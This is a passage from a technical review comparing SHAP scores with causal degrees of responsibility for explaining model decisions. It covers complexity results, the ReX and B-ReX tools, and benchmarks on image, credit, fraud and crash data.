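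SHAP is also easy to compute for read-once formulas. No two inputs to a gate share a feature, and we can rewrite each OR using AND and NOT, which produces a deterministic and decomposable circuit.

### Explaining a score or a decision

People often use SHAP to explain a model's numerical score instead of the decision based on that score, which can make SHAP easier to compute than in these comparisons. A random forest, for example, may average the outputs of many decision trees. By the additivity axiom, the forest's SHAP scores are then the averages of the trees' SHAP scores, so they are fast to compute.

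This shortcut does not work for the decision. Suppose each tree in a forest tests one clause of a monotone 2CNF formula, and the bank grants a loan only if every tree returns 1. The decision is then the value of the formula. Its SHAP scores are #P-hard to compute, and its degrees of responsibility are NP-hard to compute when all the features are 0.

The same thing happens with a bank scorecard, which adds up an applicant's points and approves anyone who reaches a threshold. SHAP scores for the total are easy to compute, because each feature's score is its points minus the average points for that feature. But suppose an approved applicant would be refused after losing 100 points or more. A feature worth 1 point belongs to a minimal set of changes that would reverse the approval only if some of the other features are worth exactly 99 points together. Deciding whether any combination adds up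 to a given total is NP-complete. SHAP scores for the approval itself are no easier to compute, because they can be used to count the possible applicants who would reach the threshold.

To compute responsibility for an output that can take many values, someone must specify which change in the output matters. SHAP users can avoid the hard calculation by explaining the total score, but a rejected applicant usually wants an explanation of the decision.

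### Two database queries

Databases allow a more direct comparison because both measures can explain the same yes-or-no answer. The usual test case is a conjunctive query, which asks whether some combination of stored facts fits a pattern. Bertossi reports that checking whether a fact is an actual cause of the answer takes polynomial time for any fixed query of this kind. Computing the fact's degree of responsibility can be much harder.

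Suppose a database has a list of buyers, a list of sellers and a table of links between people. A query asks whether any listed buyer has a link to a listed seller. Removing a person from a list breaks at least as many connections as removing one of that person's links, so we can change the answer from yes to no with the fewest deletions by removing a minimum vertex cover, which is a smallest set of people that includes at least one end of every relevant link. Finding such a set is easy here because every relevant link joins a buyer to a seller. Meliou and colleagues showed in 2010 that network flow algorithms can compute the degrees of responsibility for queries like this.

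The Shapley values for the same query are #P-hard to compute. They depend on how many groups of buyers and sellers have no links between them, and counting such groups is hard even though finding the smallest cover is easy. Livshits and colleagues proved that, for conjunctive queries that use each table at most once, computing Shapley values takes polynomial time if the query is hierarchical and is #P-hard otherwise. A query is hierarchical if, for any two variables, the sets of tables that mention them are either nested or disjoint. This query is not hierarchical because the buyer appears in the lists of buyers and links, and the seller in the lists of links and sellers, so the two sets overlap without being nested.

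The flow method also works for every hierarchical query that uses each table at most once. Among queries that use each table at most once, responsibility is therefore easy to compute whenever the Shapley value is, and sometimes even when the Shapley value is hard to compute.

This advantage can disappear when a query uses a table twice. Suppose the database has a single list of people, and the query checks whether any two of them are linked. Links can now join any two people on the list, so finding the smallest vertex cover and computing the degrees of responsibility are both NP-hard. Bertossi notes that for a fixed threshold such as 1/5, checking whether a fact's degree exceeds it is still manageable in a large database, because the exponential part of the work depends on the threshold and not on the database's size.

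### Estimating an average or a minimum

An average is easy to estimate from a sample. To estimate an interventional SHAP score, we draw a random order of the features and a random input from the background, and record how much the output changes when the feature takes the instance's value. For an output between 0 and 1, each change lies between −1 and 1. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, then guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

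2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

samples. An error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 74,000 samples for one feature, whether the model has ten features or ten thousand.

Random sampling can miss the smallest set of changes that alters the output. Suppose a classifier has 40 features, all equal to 1, and returns 1 if at least one of the first 20 is 1. Changing the output requires changing all 20, so each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1/20. If we set features to 0 or 1 at random, the chance of finding such a change is about one in a million per attempt. There is a 93 per cent chance that we find none in 74,000 attempts, and we might then conclude that no feature was a cause. SHAP's estimates would still be accurate, because the true scores are almost zero.

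A systematic search for degrees of responsibility can test every set of up to three features. The degrees it finds are exact, and any feature it has not found in a minimal set of changes has a degree of at most 1/4. With 100 yes-or-no features, this search takes 166,750 runs of the model. By contrast, a sample that estimates SHAP scores to within 0.01 could not reliably distinguish oxygen, which scored 0.007 in the fire example, from an irrelevant feature.

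How often a short search is enough depends on the model. Bertossi and colleagues searched for contingency sets of at most one feature to explain 1,020 predictions of bad credit, and found no explanation for 101 of them. Larger sets may also be hard to approximate. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys results on finding altered inputs that change a model's output. It concludes that this is hard in many cases, and proves that under certain assumptions even approximate answers are hard to find.

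Stored data can replace new runs of the model for SHAP, but rarely for responsibility. Conditional SHAP needs only the model's average output over the stored cases that match the instance on a coalition of features. Bertossi and colleagues stopped enlarging a coalition once all the matching cases had the same output, which let them compute exact scores for up to 30 features. Responsibility needs stored cases that differ from the instance in only a few features. With 30 features of ten values each and 10,000 stored cases, their bound gives a chance of about 1 in 5,000 of finding any contingency set of eight or fewer features for a random instance.

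### Exact solvers

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and software for solving logical formulas can often handle large practical problems. For example, a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment satisfying a formula, can search for an input that changes the output and differs from the instance in at most k features. If the solver finds none, this proves that every minimal set of changes has more than k features, which random sampling cannot prove. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues note that Ibrahim and colleagues have used SAT solvers to compute causes in Boolean formulas. For formulas that are not read-once, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use brute force, which takes exponential time.

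Bertossi and Reyes use answer-set programming, in which a user writes rules describing a valid solution and a solver finds the solutions. Their program changes one feature value at a time and reclassifies the instance until the output changes. Each solution is an altered instance with a different output, and further rules can keep only the solutions with the fewest changes. The remaining solutions identify the features with the highest degree of responsibility. Finding features with lower degrees requires searching larger minimal sets of changes.

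Users can also add rules that exclude impossible inputs, such as Bertossi's example of a child under six with a PhD. The classifier can be part of the program or a black box that the solver calls. If it is a black box, the solver has no formula to work with, so it must run the classifier on each altered input to get the output.

In causal models with intermediate variables, the computation also requires searching for a witness set. Urbaniak and colleagues tested an exact search that could handle only small models of this kind. Their search was a general one, so the test does not show what a specialised solver could do.

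## How do image tools turn responsibility into an explanation?

A typical input to an image classifier has about 50,000 pixels, too many for any exact method to search all their combinations. Image tools therefore approximate each pixel's responsibility and use the result to decide which pixels to show. The most developed of these tools is ReX (Causal Responsibility eXplanations), formerly called DeepCover according to *You Only Explain Once* (2023). *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives the full algorithm.

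ReX uses an input-output causal model in which each pixel has two settings, its original value and a masking value, normally 0. It looks for a small set of pixels that still produces the original label when all the others are masked. For one photograph of a ladybird, that set covers less than 1 per cent of the image.

### From blocks to pixels

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangular blocks.
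2. Run the classifier on the 14 partly masked versions of the image, and note which ones keep the original label.
3. Give each block a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other blocks to mask before masking this one changes the label.
4. Divide the responsible blocks into four again and repeat, stopping when a block has fewer than 10 pixels or all four blocks score the same.
5. Start again with a new random division, 20 times by default, and average the scores of each pixel.
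6. Add pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest scores, until the original label returns.

Suppose an image tool divides a photograph of a bus into blocks, with the rear wheel in A, the front wheel in B, the windows in C and only sky in D. The classifier returns "bus" if A is visible, or if B and C are both visible.

| Block | Other blocks to mask first | 1/(k + 1) | Smallest set that is enough | 1/(size of that set) |
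| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B or C | 1/2 | A | 1 |
| B | A | 1/2 | B and C | 1/2 |
| C | A | 1/2 | B and C | 1/2 |
| D | Never decisive | 0 | None | 0 |

By default, ReX then continues with only the smallest combination that keeps the label, which here is A. If it continued with B and C, it would divide each in turn while the other stayed visible, because neither keeps the label alone.

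The last column is there because Chockler and colleagues describe the score in two ways that do not always agree. Their pseudocode uses 1/(k + 1), but their formal definition uses 1 divided by the size of the smallest set that is enough for the label. When two blocks are both required, their text gives each a score of 1/2, as the definition does, but the pseudocode's formula would give each 1. The two formulas differ in the same way as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility and Biradar and colleagues' responsibility index.

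### What the averaging does

A single division may happen to split the image in an unhelpful place. If the important part lies in the middle, for example, all four blocks may be equally responsible, and their scores don't show where to look. In a real photograph of a partly hidden bus, one division gave only a crude map, but after 100 divisions the highest scores were clearly around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

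Averaging also lets ReX give different scores to pixels that have the same exact degree of responsibility. If the smallest set that is enough for a label has 2,000 pixels, the formal definition gives each of them a score of 1/2,000. The peaks that ReX finds inside such a set come from averaging over random divisions, so a ReX heat map does not show exact degrees of responsibility. This average also differs from Shapley's because it has no fixed total and does not weight coalitions by size.

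The final pixel set is better supported than the map because ReX checks that the classifier gives those pixels the original label, though the set may still contain unnecessary pixels. ReX also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible blocks, which keeps the number of classifier runs from growing faster than the number of pixels. Chockler and colleagues admit that the assumption could fail, especially for images designed to mislead a classifier.

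### What the pixels explain

Halpern defines an explanation as a minimal set of values that guarantees the outcome in every situation someone considers possible. Wherever these values and the outcome occur together, at least one of the values must also be part of an actual cause. This requirement excludes cases like the obedient gang member's shot, which was sufficient but not part of a cause.

Chockler and Halpern prove that image classifiers meet the second requirement if the pixels are causally independent, every combination of pixel values is possible, the output depends only on the pixels, and some combination changes the output. Any minimal set of pixels that guarantees the label is then an explanation in Halpern's sense.

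The strength of the guarantee depends on which situations are considered. Kelly and Chockler prove that the result is an abductive explanation if the situations include every possible image. ReX considers only one situation, in which all the other pixels are masked. In the ladybird photograph, a small set of pixels was enough to produce the label "ladybird", but adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to a kind of newt.

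Chockler and colleagues also prove that if a completely masked image gets a different label, the minimal sets that ReX approximates are actual causes under the modified definition. However, they are causes of the blank image not getting the original label. ReX restores pixels to a blank image, whereas applying the definitions to loan applicants meant changing values in the original instance. In the invented example, restoring A to a blank image is enough to get the label "bus", but masking A in the original photograph does not change the label.

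### Enough, needed, or both

Kelly and Chockler separate these questions by defining three kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that gets the original label when all the others are masked.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the label while all the others stay visible.
- A complete explanation is a minimal set that does both.

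The invented bus has two sufficient explanations, A alone and B with C. It has two necessary explanations, A with B and A with C, and both are also complete. A necessary explanation is an actual cause of the photograph's label when masking is the only change allowed. If extra pixels can change a label, as they did for the ladybird, a sufficient and a necessary explanation may have no pixels in common.

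A classifier can give the same label with much lower confidence. One network was 60 per cent confident that a photograph showed a washbasin, but only 4 per cent confident when given just the sufficient pixels. Kelly and Chockler therefore also look for 1-complete explanations, which are complete and give the same confidence as the original image. The 1-complete explanation for the washbasin required 82 per cent of the image.

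They measured both kinds of explanation for three networks and three collections of photographs. They also applied the same search to pixel rankings from LIME and from Grad-CAM, which ranks parts of an image using signals inside the network.

| Source of the ranking | Sufficient explanation, average share of image | 1-complete explanation, average share of image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
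| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% for one network, 61% for another | 59% |

ReX had a clear advantage for sufficient explanations but almost none for 1-complete ones. The figures suggest that someone who sees only the sufficient pixels learns little about why the network was as confident as it was. Finding all the explanations took about 6 seconds per image for two of the networks and 16 seconds for the third.

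When Kelly and Chockler masked a complete explanation for a photograph of a colobus monkey, the network changed its label to guenon, another kind of monkey. The network needed the masked pixels, around the animal's muzzle, to tell the two apart.

### Comparisons with SHAP and other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on four image datasets and three networks. Two estimate Shapley values: KernelSHAP, which runs the model on sampled coalitions, and GradientSHAP, which uses the model's gradients. RISE, another of the eight, masks random parts of the image and averages the results.

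In the table below, size is the share of the image needed to recover the label when adding pixels in each tool's order. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels appear on a blank image, so higher is better. The deletion score measures how much confidence remains as pixels disappear from the original, so lower is usually considered better. Both scores are relative to the original confidence and can exceed 1. All figures are for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

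| Tool | Size, ResNet50 | Size, ViT | Size, ConvNext | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

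ReX produced the smallest explanations for every network and collection. Because ReX is designed to minimise explanation size, this is good evidence that the algorithm works but weaker evidence that its explanations are better. ReX also had the best insertion scores for ResNet50, while LIME had the best for ViT.

GradientSHAP had the best deletion score in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and collection. Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure of quality because an image may contain several explanations. One photograph of a starfish had four separate patches that were each enough for the label, so the label could stay the same until all four were deleted. That is a fair objection for the starfish, but deletion is also the closest of these measures to a but-for test. Without it, the comparison is mostly about which pixels are enough for a label rather than which pixels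 the label depended on.

KernelSHAP seems to have failed to estimate Shapley values. Its insertion and deletion scores are almost equal for every network and collection. A random ranking would give the same pattern, because adding pixels to a blank image in random order produces the same kinds of partly masked images as removing them in random order. All the tools ran with their default settings, which may have given KernelSHAP far too few samples for this many pixels. Chockler and colleagues suggest that explaining images is "not a natural fit" for KernelSHAP, but the experiment provides little evidence about how exact SHAP scores would have done.

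They also checked how many of the pixels each tool picked lay inside outlines people had drawn around the objects. In one collection of images, 64 per cent of ReX's pixels for ResNet50 lay inside the outline, compared with 29 per cent for GradientSHAP. In another, Grad-CAM and LIME did slightly better than ReX. A network may use the background, so these figures partly measure whether it uses the same evidence as people.

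A fairer test used photographs with black patches added where they did not change the label. For ResNet50, 97 per cent of the pixels in ReX's explanations lay outside the patches, compared with 92 per cent for KernelSHAP and 85 per cent for GradientSHAP.

ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including the search for a minimal set. Grad-CAM took about 4 seconds with the same search. RISE needed about 10 seconds for its ranking alone.

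### One photograph, many networks

The sizes for ViT in the table are much larger than those for the other two networks. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) studied such differences by running ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 15 models, three from each of five architectures.

| Architecture | Average size of the sufficient set, by model |
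| --- | --- |
| ConvNext | 5–8% of the image |
| EVA | 5–7% |
| ViT | 10–16% |
| ResNet | 13–14% |
| Inception | 23–25% |

ReX can also pick out largely different pixels for two models that agree on the label. Kelly and colleagues compared the most accurate model from each of five architectures, using only photographs that all five had classified correctly. They measured the overlap between explanations on a scale from 0, for no shared pixels, to 1, for identical sets. For each pair of models, the average overlap was between 0.14 and 0.30.

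Sets for wrong labels were larger than sets for correct ones by an average of about 2.6 percentage points of the image. Kelly and colleagues propose using set size as an extra check on a model's output, but such a small difference would not identify many individual mistakes.

They suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, where a model has learned its training data too closely. They also suggest that models with large sets may handle masked images less well. If so, the size of a ReX explanation depends on how the network reacts to masking as well as on what it used in the original photograph.

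### Is a masked image still a fair test?

The main objection to ReX is that a network's response to the altered images may reveal little about how it classified the original. A photograph with 96 per cent of its pixels set to 0 is unlike anything in the network's training data, and Kelly and colleagues accept that the same is true of nearly every image ReX tests.

The same objection applies to SHAP, which has to fill in missing pixels. It may apply more strongly to sufficient explanations, because they rely on images that are almost entirely masked, while a Shapley value also averages over images with only a few pixels missing. Small necessary explanations have an advantage because most of the photograph stays visible.

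Chockler and colleagues point out that a photograph with something in front of its subject is still a valid image, and that covering some pixels does not change the others. This supports the assumption that pixels are causally independent, but it does not show that a network processes a nearly blank image as it would an ordinary one.

In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched a photograph of an ibex for pixels sufficient for the label "ibex", using four different masking values. Each time, the network labelled the result "ibex", although none of the four sets of pixels included any part of the animal. The masking value itself was apparently helping to produce the label.

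ConvAD switches off parts of the network instead of changing the image. It is implemented for convolutional networks, in which each unit in a layer receives signals from a small region of the layer before. The method tracks which units depend on the pixels to be ignored. Before each convolution, it sets a unit to zero if none of that unit's input comes from the remaining pixels. When there are no pixels to ignore, the altered network behaves exactly like the original.

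Chanchal and colleagues tested ConvAD on three networks, using 150 images from each of three collections. In one test, they pasted each explanation onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network gave it the same label. ConvAD's explanations were on average 30 to 40 per cent more robust than those from other methods, and up to 22 per cent more likely to get the same label from a different network. No single masking value was best in all cases.

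The new explanations differed from the old ones in more than size. On the same scale of overlap from 0 to 1, explanations made with different masking values scored between 0.56 and 0.78 with one another, but at most 0.47 with ConvAD's. For these networks, then, the method of removing a pixel strongly affects which pixels appear in the explanation.

ConvAD is an improvement, but it does not fully answer the objection. A network with most of its units set to zero is arguably in an unfamiliar state too. Even ConvAD's explanations kept their label on only about 20 per cent of backgrounds taken from photographs of other things. Units on the border between kept and ignored pixels still mix the two. Unlike ReX, ConvAD also needs access to the inside of the network, and so far it works only for convolutional networks.

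This reply doesn't favour responsibility over averaging either. Chanchal and colleagues also used ConvAD with LIME and Grad-CAM, and someone could calculate a coalition's value for SHAP by switching off the units that depend on the absent pixels.

### Crashes and event logs

Researchers have extended these methods beyond images, for instance with B-ReX, a version for Boolean data. Removing a feature is more natural in some of these settings. For example, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) explains why a simulated self-driving car crashed on a track with obstacles, and removing one obstacle still leaves an ordinary track.

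The explanation for a crash is the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces it when the others are removed. Applying the image method to crashes required two changes. First, an explanation can include only obstacles that the car's sensors detected before the crash. Second, the car has to crash in the same way, for example by hitting the same obstacle. In one case, the car crashed somewhere else when the second obstacle was removed, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

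On 32 crashes, Elimelech and colleagues compared an exhaustive search with one guided by responsibility. The guided search first removes random sets of obstacles to estimate each obstacle's responsibility. It then adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and finally looks for a smaller set among them. The table gives medians, with 200 simulations set aside for the first stage.

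| Obstacles on the track | Size of explanation | Simulations, exhaustive search | Simulations, guided search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search always found an explanation of the smallest possible size, but it saved work only on tracks with 12 or more obstacles. Without the last stage, it needed about 206 simulations, and the median explanation grew to between 5 and 7.5 obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues note that necessary explanations might suit failures better, since they would identify which obstacles to remove to prevent the crash.

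*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) applies responsibility to sequences of events, such as the steps in a patient's treatment. A process monitor is a model that predicts the outcome of such a sequence. Blanking out one event could leave a sequence that never happens in practice, because later events depend on earlier ones. The paper's tool, AC4PM, therefore compares the actual sequence with recorded ones and with 100 realistic alternatives generated by a neural network. It searches for minimal sets of changed events associated with a different prediction.

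AC4PM handles dependent inputs, but it does not use the full Halpern–Pearl definition. In an example from Yaacov and colleagues, a blood transfusion causes both an allergic reaction and high potassium levels, and the patient dies of the allergic reaction before the potassium can kill them. Identifying the allergic reaction as the cause requires a witness set, as it did for Suzy's throw. AC4PM always leaves the witness set empty, because holding later events fixed could produce an impossible sequence.

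Yaacov and colleagues compared AC4PM with LIME and KernelSHAP on 22 datasets, running each tool ten times on ten sequences per dataset. With a neural network as the monitor, AC4PM's explanations were smaller than LIME's on 21 datasets. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets. On the other 10, AC4PM was always faster, and its explanations were smaller than SHAP's on 6 and larger on 4. Each was more consistent from run to run on 5 of the 10. With a monitor based on decision trees, SHAP gave smaller explanations on all three datasets about sepsis patients.

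AC4PM was slowest on long sequences. On the dataset with the longest average sequences, it took 571 seconds per explanation for the neural network, compared with 29 seconds for LIME.

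## What do direct comparisons on tabular data show?

A tool needs no masking value for records about bank customers or card payments, because it can replace one recorded value with another. But when a feature such as birthplace has many possible values, a single unusual one may reverse a decision. Alice's birthplace, for example, has a degree of responsibility of 1 for her loan denial, although hardly any birthplace except Luxembourg would have got her the loan. Bertossi and colleagues therefore added averaging to the responsibility measure before comparing it with SHAP.

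### Responsibility with an average inside it

Their simpler score, COUNTER, keeps every feature but one at the instance's values and draws the remaining one at random from the population. For a classifier f, an instance x and a feature i,

COUNTER(i) = f(x) − E[ f(X) | Xⱼ = xⱼ for every j other than i ]

If an output of 1 means a denial, COUNTER is the probability that giving the feature a random value would have reversed the denial. Alice's birthplace scores almost 0 because very few people come from Luxembourg.

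A feature that cannot reverse the output by itself has a COUNTER score of 0. The second score, RESP, also covers features that need help from others:

1. Compute the feature's COUNTER score. If it is above 0, it is also the RESP score.
2. Otherwise, change one other feature to a value that leaves the denial in place, and then redraw the feature being scored. Try every such change, take the highest probability of a reversal, and divide it by 2.
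3. If the result is still 0, change two other features first and divide by 3, and so on.

Bertossi gives the example of an 18-year-old whose loan application fails. Being 25 would have got him the loan. A higher income would have done so only if he had also lived in Brooklyn instead of Harlem. The ordinary degrees of responsibility are 1 for age and 1/2 for income. But suppose 25 is the only age that would get him the loan and 2 per cent of customers are 25, while 60 per cent of customers earn enough to get the loan in Brooklyn. RESP is then 0.02 for age and 0.6/2 = 0.3 for income. In 2026, Bertossi still cited RESP as the way to extend responsibility to features with more than two values.

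The average has a cost. For a yes-or-no feature that is independent of the others, let p be the share of the population with the instance's value, and k the size of the smallest contingency set. Then

RESP = (1 − p) / (k + 1)

This RESP score is the degree of responsibility multiplied by 1 − p, the rarity factor that also appears in SHAP scores. RESP therefore reverses the degree of responsibility's ranking in the classifier structured like a fire that needs oxygen and either lightning or a match.

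| Feature | Share of population with this value | SHAP score | Degree of responsibility | RESP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen | 99% | 0.007 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Lightning | 10% | 0.402 | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| Match | 10% | 0.402 | 1/2 | 0.45 |

Defining RESP to draw only values that differ from the actual one would avoid this. Oxygen would score 1 again, and Alice's birthplace would still score low.

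Stopping at the smallest contingency set that works can also, oddly, lower a feature's score when the feature gains a way to change the output. Suppose half of the population's values for a feature would reverse a denial if one other feature also changed, but none would do so alone. RESP is 0.5/2 = 0.25. If one value in a thousand then becomes able to reverse the denial alone, RESP falls to 0.001.

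RESP thus combines responsibility with averaging. Bertossi and colleagues also prove that COUNTER, divided by the number of features, is the part of a SHAP score that comes from adding the feature last.

### A test on credit applicants

Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP and SHAP on data from a public challenge set by the credit-scoring company FICO. The task is to use 23 features, such as the number of recent credit inquiries, to predict whether an applicant will make a payment more than 90 days late. They trained a model and explained its output for the 1,020 test applicants it classified as bad risks.

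Bertossi and colleagues used a white-box explanation, which reads the model's internal weights, as their benchmark. The model computes a risk from each of ten groups of related features, then combines the ten risks. The white-box explanation picks the two groups that contributed most to the applicant's result, and up to two features from each. Another team designed both the model and its explanation but did not publish enough detail for an exact copy, so Bertossi and colleagues built their own version.

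The comparison covers the top four features under each method. The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. The last row shows the overlap for two sets of four features chosen at random from the 23.

| Comparison | Average Jaccard overlap | Applicants with at least one shared feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RESP and white-box | 0.276 | 86.8% |
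| SHAP and white-box | 0.213 | 88.5% |
| RESP and SHAP | 0.263 | not reported |
| Two random sets | 0.106 | 56% |

RESP is slightly closer to the white-box explanation on average. Two sets of four features score 0.14 if they share one feature and 0.33 if they share two, so the gap between RESP's 0.276 and SHAP's 0.213 is equivalent to sharing about a third of a feature more. SHAP overlaps with the white-box explanation for a slightly larger share of applicants, partly because the limit of one feature per contingency set left 101 applicants without a RESP explanation. For about 96 per cent of the other 919, the RESP explanation shared at least one feature with the white-box explanation.

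The white-box explanation is also a doubtful benchmark. For one applicant, it ranked two features about late payments first and second, and an external risk estimate third. Raising the risk estimate from 61 to 81 would have changed the output, but changing either late-payment feature alone would not. The white-box explanation uses only the weights for the applicant's actual values, so it doesn't account for how different the weights for other values are. It never ranked the external risk estimate first for any applicant, whereas RESP often did.

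Bertossi and colleagues count this in favour of RESP. But they also treat agreement with the white-box explanation as evidence for RESP, and the two arguments are hard to reconcile. SHAP deserves the same credit on this point, because it ranked the external estimate first more often than almost any other feature.

They also argue that RESP is better because its top features vary more from one applicant to another. This variation is useful if applicants were denied for different reasons, but the top features in a random ranking would vary even more.

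### Two scores, two populations

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two scores used different background distributions. RESP treated the features as independent because it requires near-copies of an applicant, which stored data rarely contain. SHAP used the stored data because exact scores for independent features were too hard to compute. This amounts to comparing an interventional form of responsibility with a conditional form of SHAP.

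Both RESP and the white-box explanation most often ranked the number of months since the last credit inquiry, excluding inquiries from the past week, as the top feature. SHAP never ranked it first. Bertossi and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to how SHAP weights coalitions. They argue that the feature was bound to score low because SHAP puts most of its weight on the smallest and largest coalitions. For each value of the feature, the test data contained similar numbers of good and bad outcomes, so adding it to the empty coalition barely changed the expected output. Large coalitions contributed nothing because almost no stored applicants matched on so many features.

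The last step is wrong because every coalition size has the same total weight, 1/23. Each middle-sized coalition has a tiny weight, but there are many of them. The feature must therefore also have added little to coalitions of a few features, which their argument does not explain.

Bertossi and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP, which usually treats the features as independent. It rarely ranked the inquiry feature first either, so a shared distribution might not have removed the disagreement. KernelSHAP took 0.78 seconds per applicant, and the exact scores took 19.8. Its average overlap with the exact scores was 0.44, and for 58 per cent of applicants the two lists of four features had at most two in common. Bertossi and colleagues attribute the low overlap to approximation error, but some of it may come from treating the features as independent instead of using the stored data.

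### Card fraud and running time

The second dataset has 284,807 credit card transactions, each with 30 numerical features. A logistic regression model labelled 846 of the 28,481 test transactions as fraud. The whole dataset contains only 492 real frauds, so most of these labels were wrong, and the scores mainly explain why the model mistakenly labelled transactions as fraud.

Both methods needed the features grouped into ranges, or buckets, because almost no two transactions have exactly the same value. More buckets slowed RESP but sped up the exact SHAP algorithm. RESP has to try every bucket of a feature, so its running time rose from under 4 minutes with 10 buckets per feature to about 11 hours with 500. The exact SHAP algorithm needs fewer coalitions when the buckets are narrow, because fewer transactions match. It took 17 minutes with 8,000 buckets and more than 16 hours with 500, and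 did not finish within 24 hours with 100.

RESP gave similar top features with 10 to 500 buckets, while SHAP's became more evenly spread as the buckets narrowed. If any one feature's value is enough to identify a transaction in the stored data, the first feature in each order gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. This weakness comes from using stored data with precise measurements, and interventional SHAP would not have it.

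With 500 buckets, RESP was faster, but its contingency sets again had at most one feature. The average overlap between RESP's and SHAP's top four features was 0.22. But RESP's top feature was among SHAP's top four for 75.4 per cent of transactions, and SHAP's was among RESP's top four for 67.4 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for a feature chosen at random.

### Changing only the averaging

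An earlier experiment, in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, avoids the problem of different distributions. It compares six scores that all start from whether changing a set of features can alter the output. They include Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility and the Shapley share, which is the same as the repaired score that Létoffé and colleagues later proposed. Since both give each set the same value, any difference between them comes from how they combine the sets.

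The experiment used census data and a decision tree that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The tree was small enough to compute the scores exactly. For 1,000 people, the researchers tested whether changing the features each score ranked highest could alter the prediction, and whether holding those features fixed guaranteed it. The last row shows how often any set of that size would have passed each test.

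| Score | Top 1 can alter | Top 2 can alter | Top 3 can alter | Top 3 guarantee | Top 5 guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree of responsibility | 98.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.4% | 98.4% |
| Shapley share | 98.0% | 98.9% | 100% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Best possible set | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 86.2% | 100% |

The two scores perform almost equally, with the Shapley share slightly better on guarantees. Most of the difference comes from ties within the responsibility scores. For one self-employed man of 49, seven features had a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and an eighth had 1/3, so the top features were ranked by their column order in the dataset. The Shapley shares separated them, with capital gains at 0.243, age at 0.210 and weekly hours at 0.066.

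The column order sometimes helped responsibility. For this man, it led responsibility to pick age and employment, which together could change the prediction, while the two features with the highest Shapley shares could not. The researchers attributed the small lead in the second column to this kind of luck.

This result does not transfer directly to SHAP, which defines a coalition's value as an expected output. The experiment did not include SHAP because the usual software scores each category of a feature separately, so its scores were not comparable. But the result suggests that averaging by itself does little harm and can help by breaking ties.

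### Random formulas with known answers

To build a benchmark with exact right answers, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated random Boolean formulas with 3 to 10 variables, ten for each size. Some formulas were monotone, using only AND and OR, while the others could also use NOT and XOR. They trained a neural network to compute each formula perfectly. Every network had 12 inputs, so at least two were irrelevant.

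The right answer for each input was the exact degree of responsibility of every variable. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues measured each tool's error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two lists of shares that each add up to 1. If p and q are the two lists and m is their average,

divergence = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is 0 when the lists are identical and grows as they move apart.

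Their own tool, B-ReX, adapts the ReX image tool to Boolean data. Like ReX, it repeatedly masks blocks of the input, scores each block and divides the responsible ones, but it masks variables by marking them as unassigned.

The formulas follow a three-valued logic. An OR with one true input is true even if the other input is unassigned, but if both inputs are unassigned, the OR is too. Suppose the formula is x1 OR x2, both variables are true, and B-ReX starts with them in one block. Masking the block changes the output, so the block scores 1. Once B-ReX splits the block, masking x1 alone changes nothing, but masking x1 when x2 is already masked changes the output, so each variable gets the correct score of 1/2.

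ReX divides an image at random. B-ReX instead uses its earlier estimates to form blocks with roughly equal total responsibility, so it groups unimportant variables together and examines the important ones more closely.

The other tools came from the Captum software library. Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and Saliency use signals from inside the network, while the two Shapley tools only run it on altered inputs. The table shows the average divergence from exact responsibility, so lower values are better.

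| Tool | 3 variables, non-monotone | 10 variables, non-monotone | 10 variables, monotone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-ReX | 0.021 | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.075 |
| DeepLift | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.072 |
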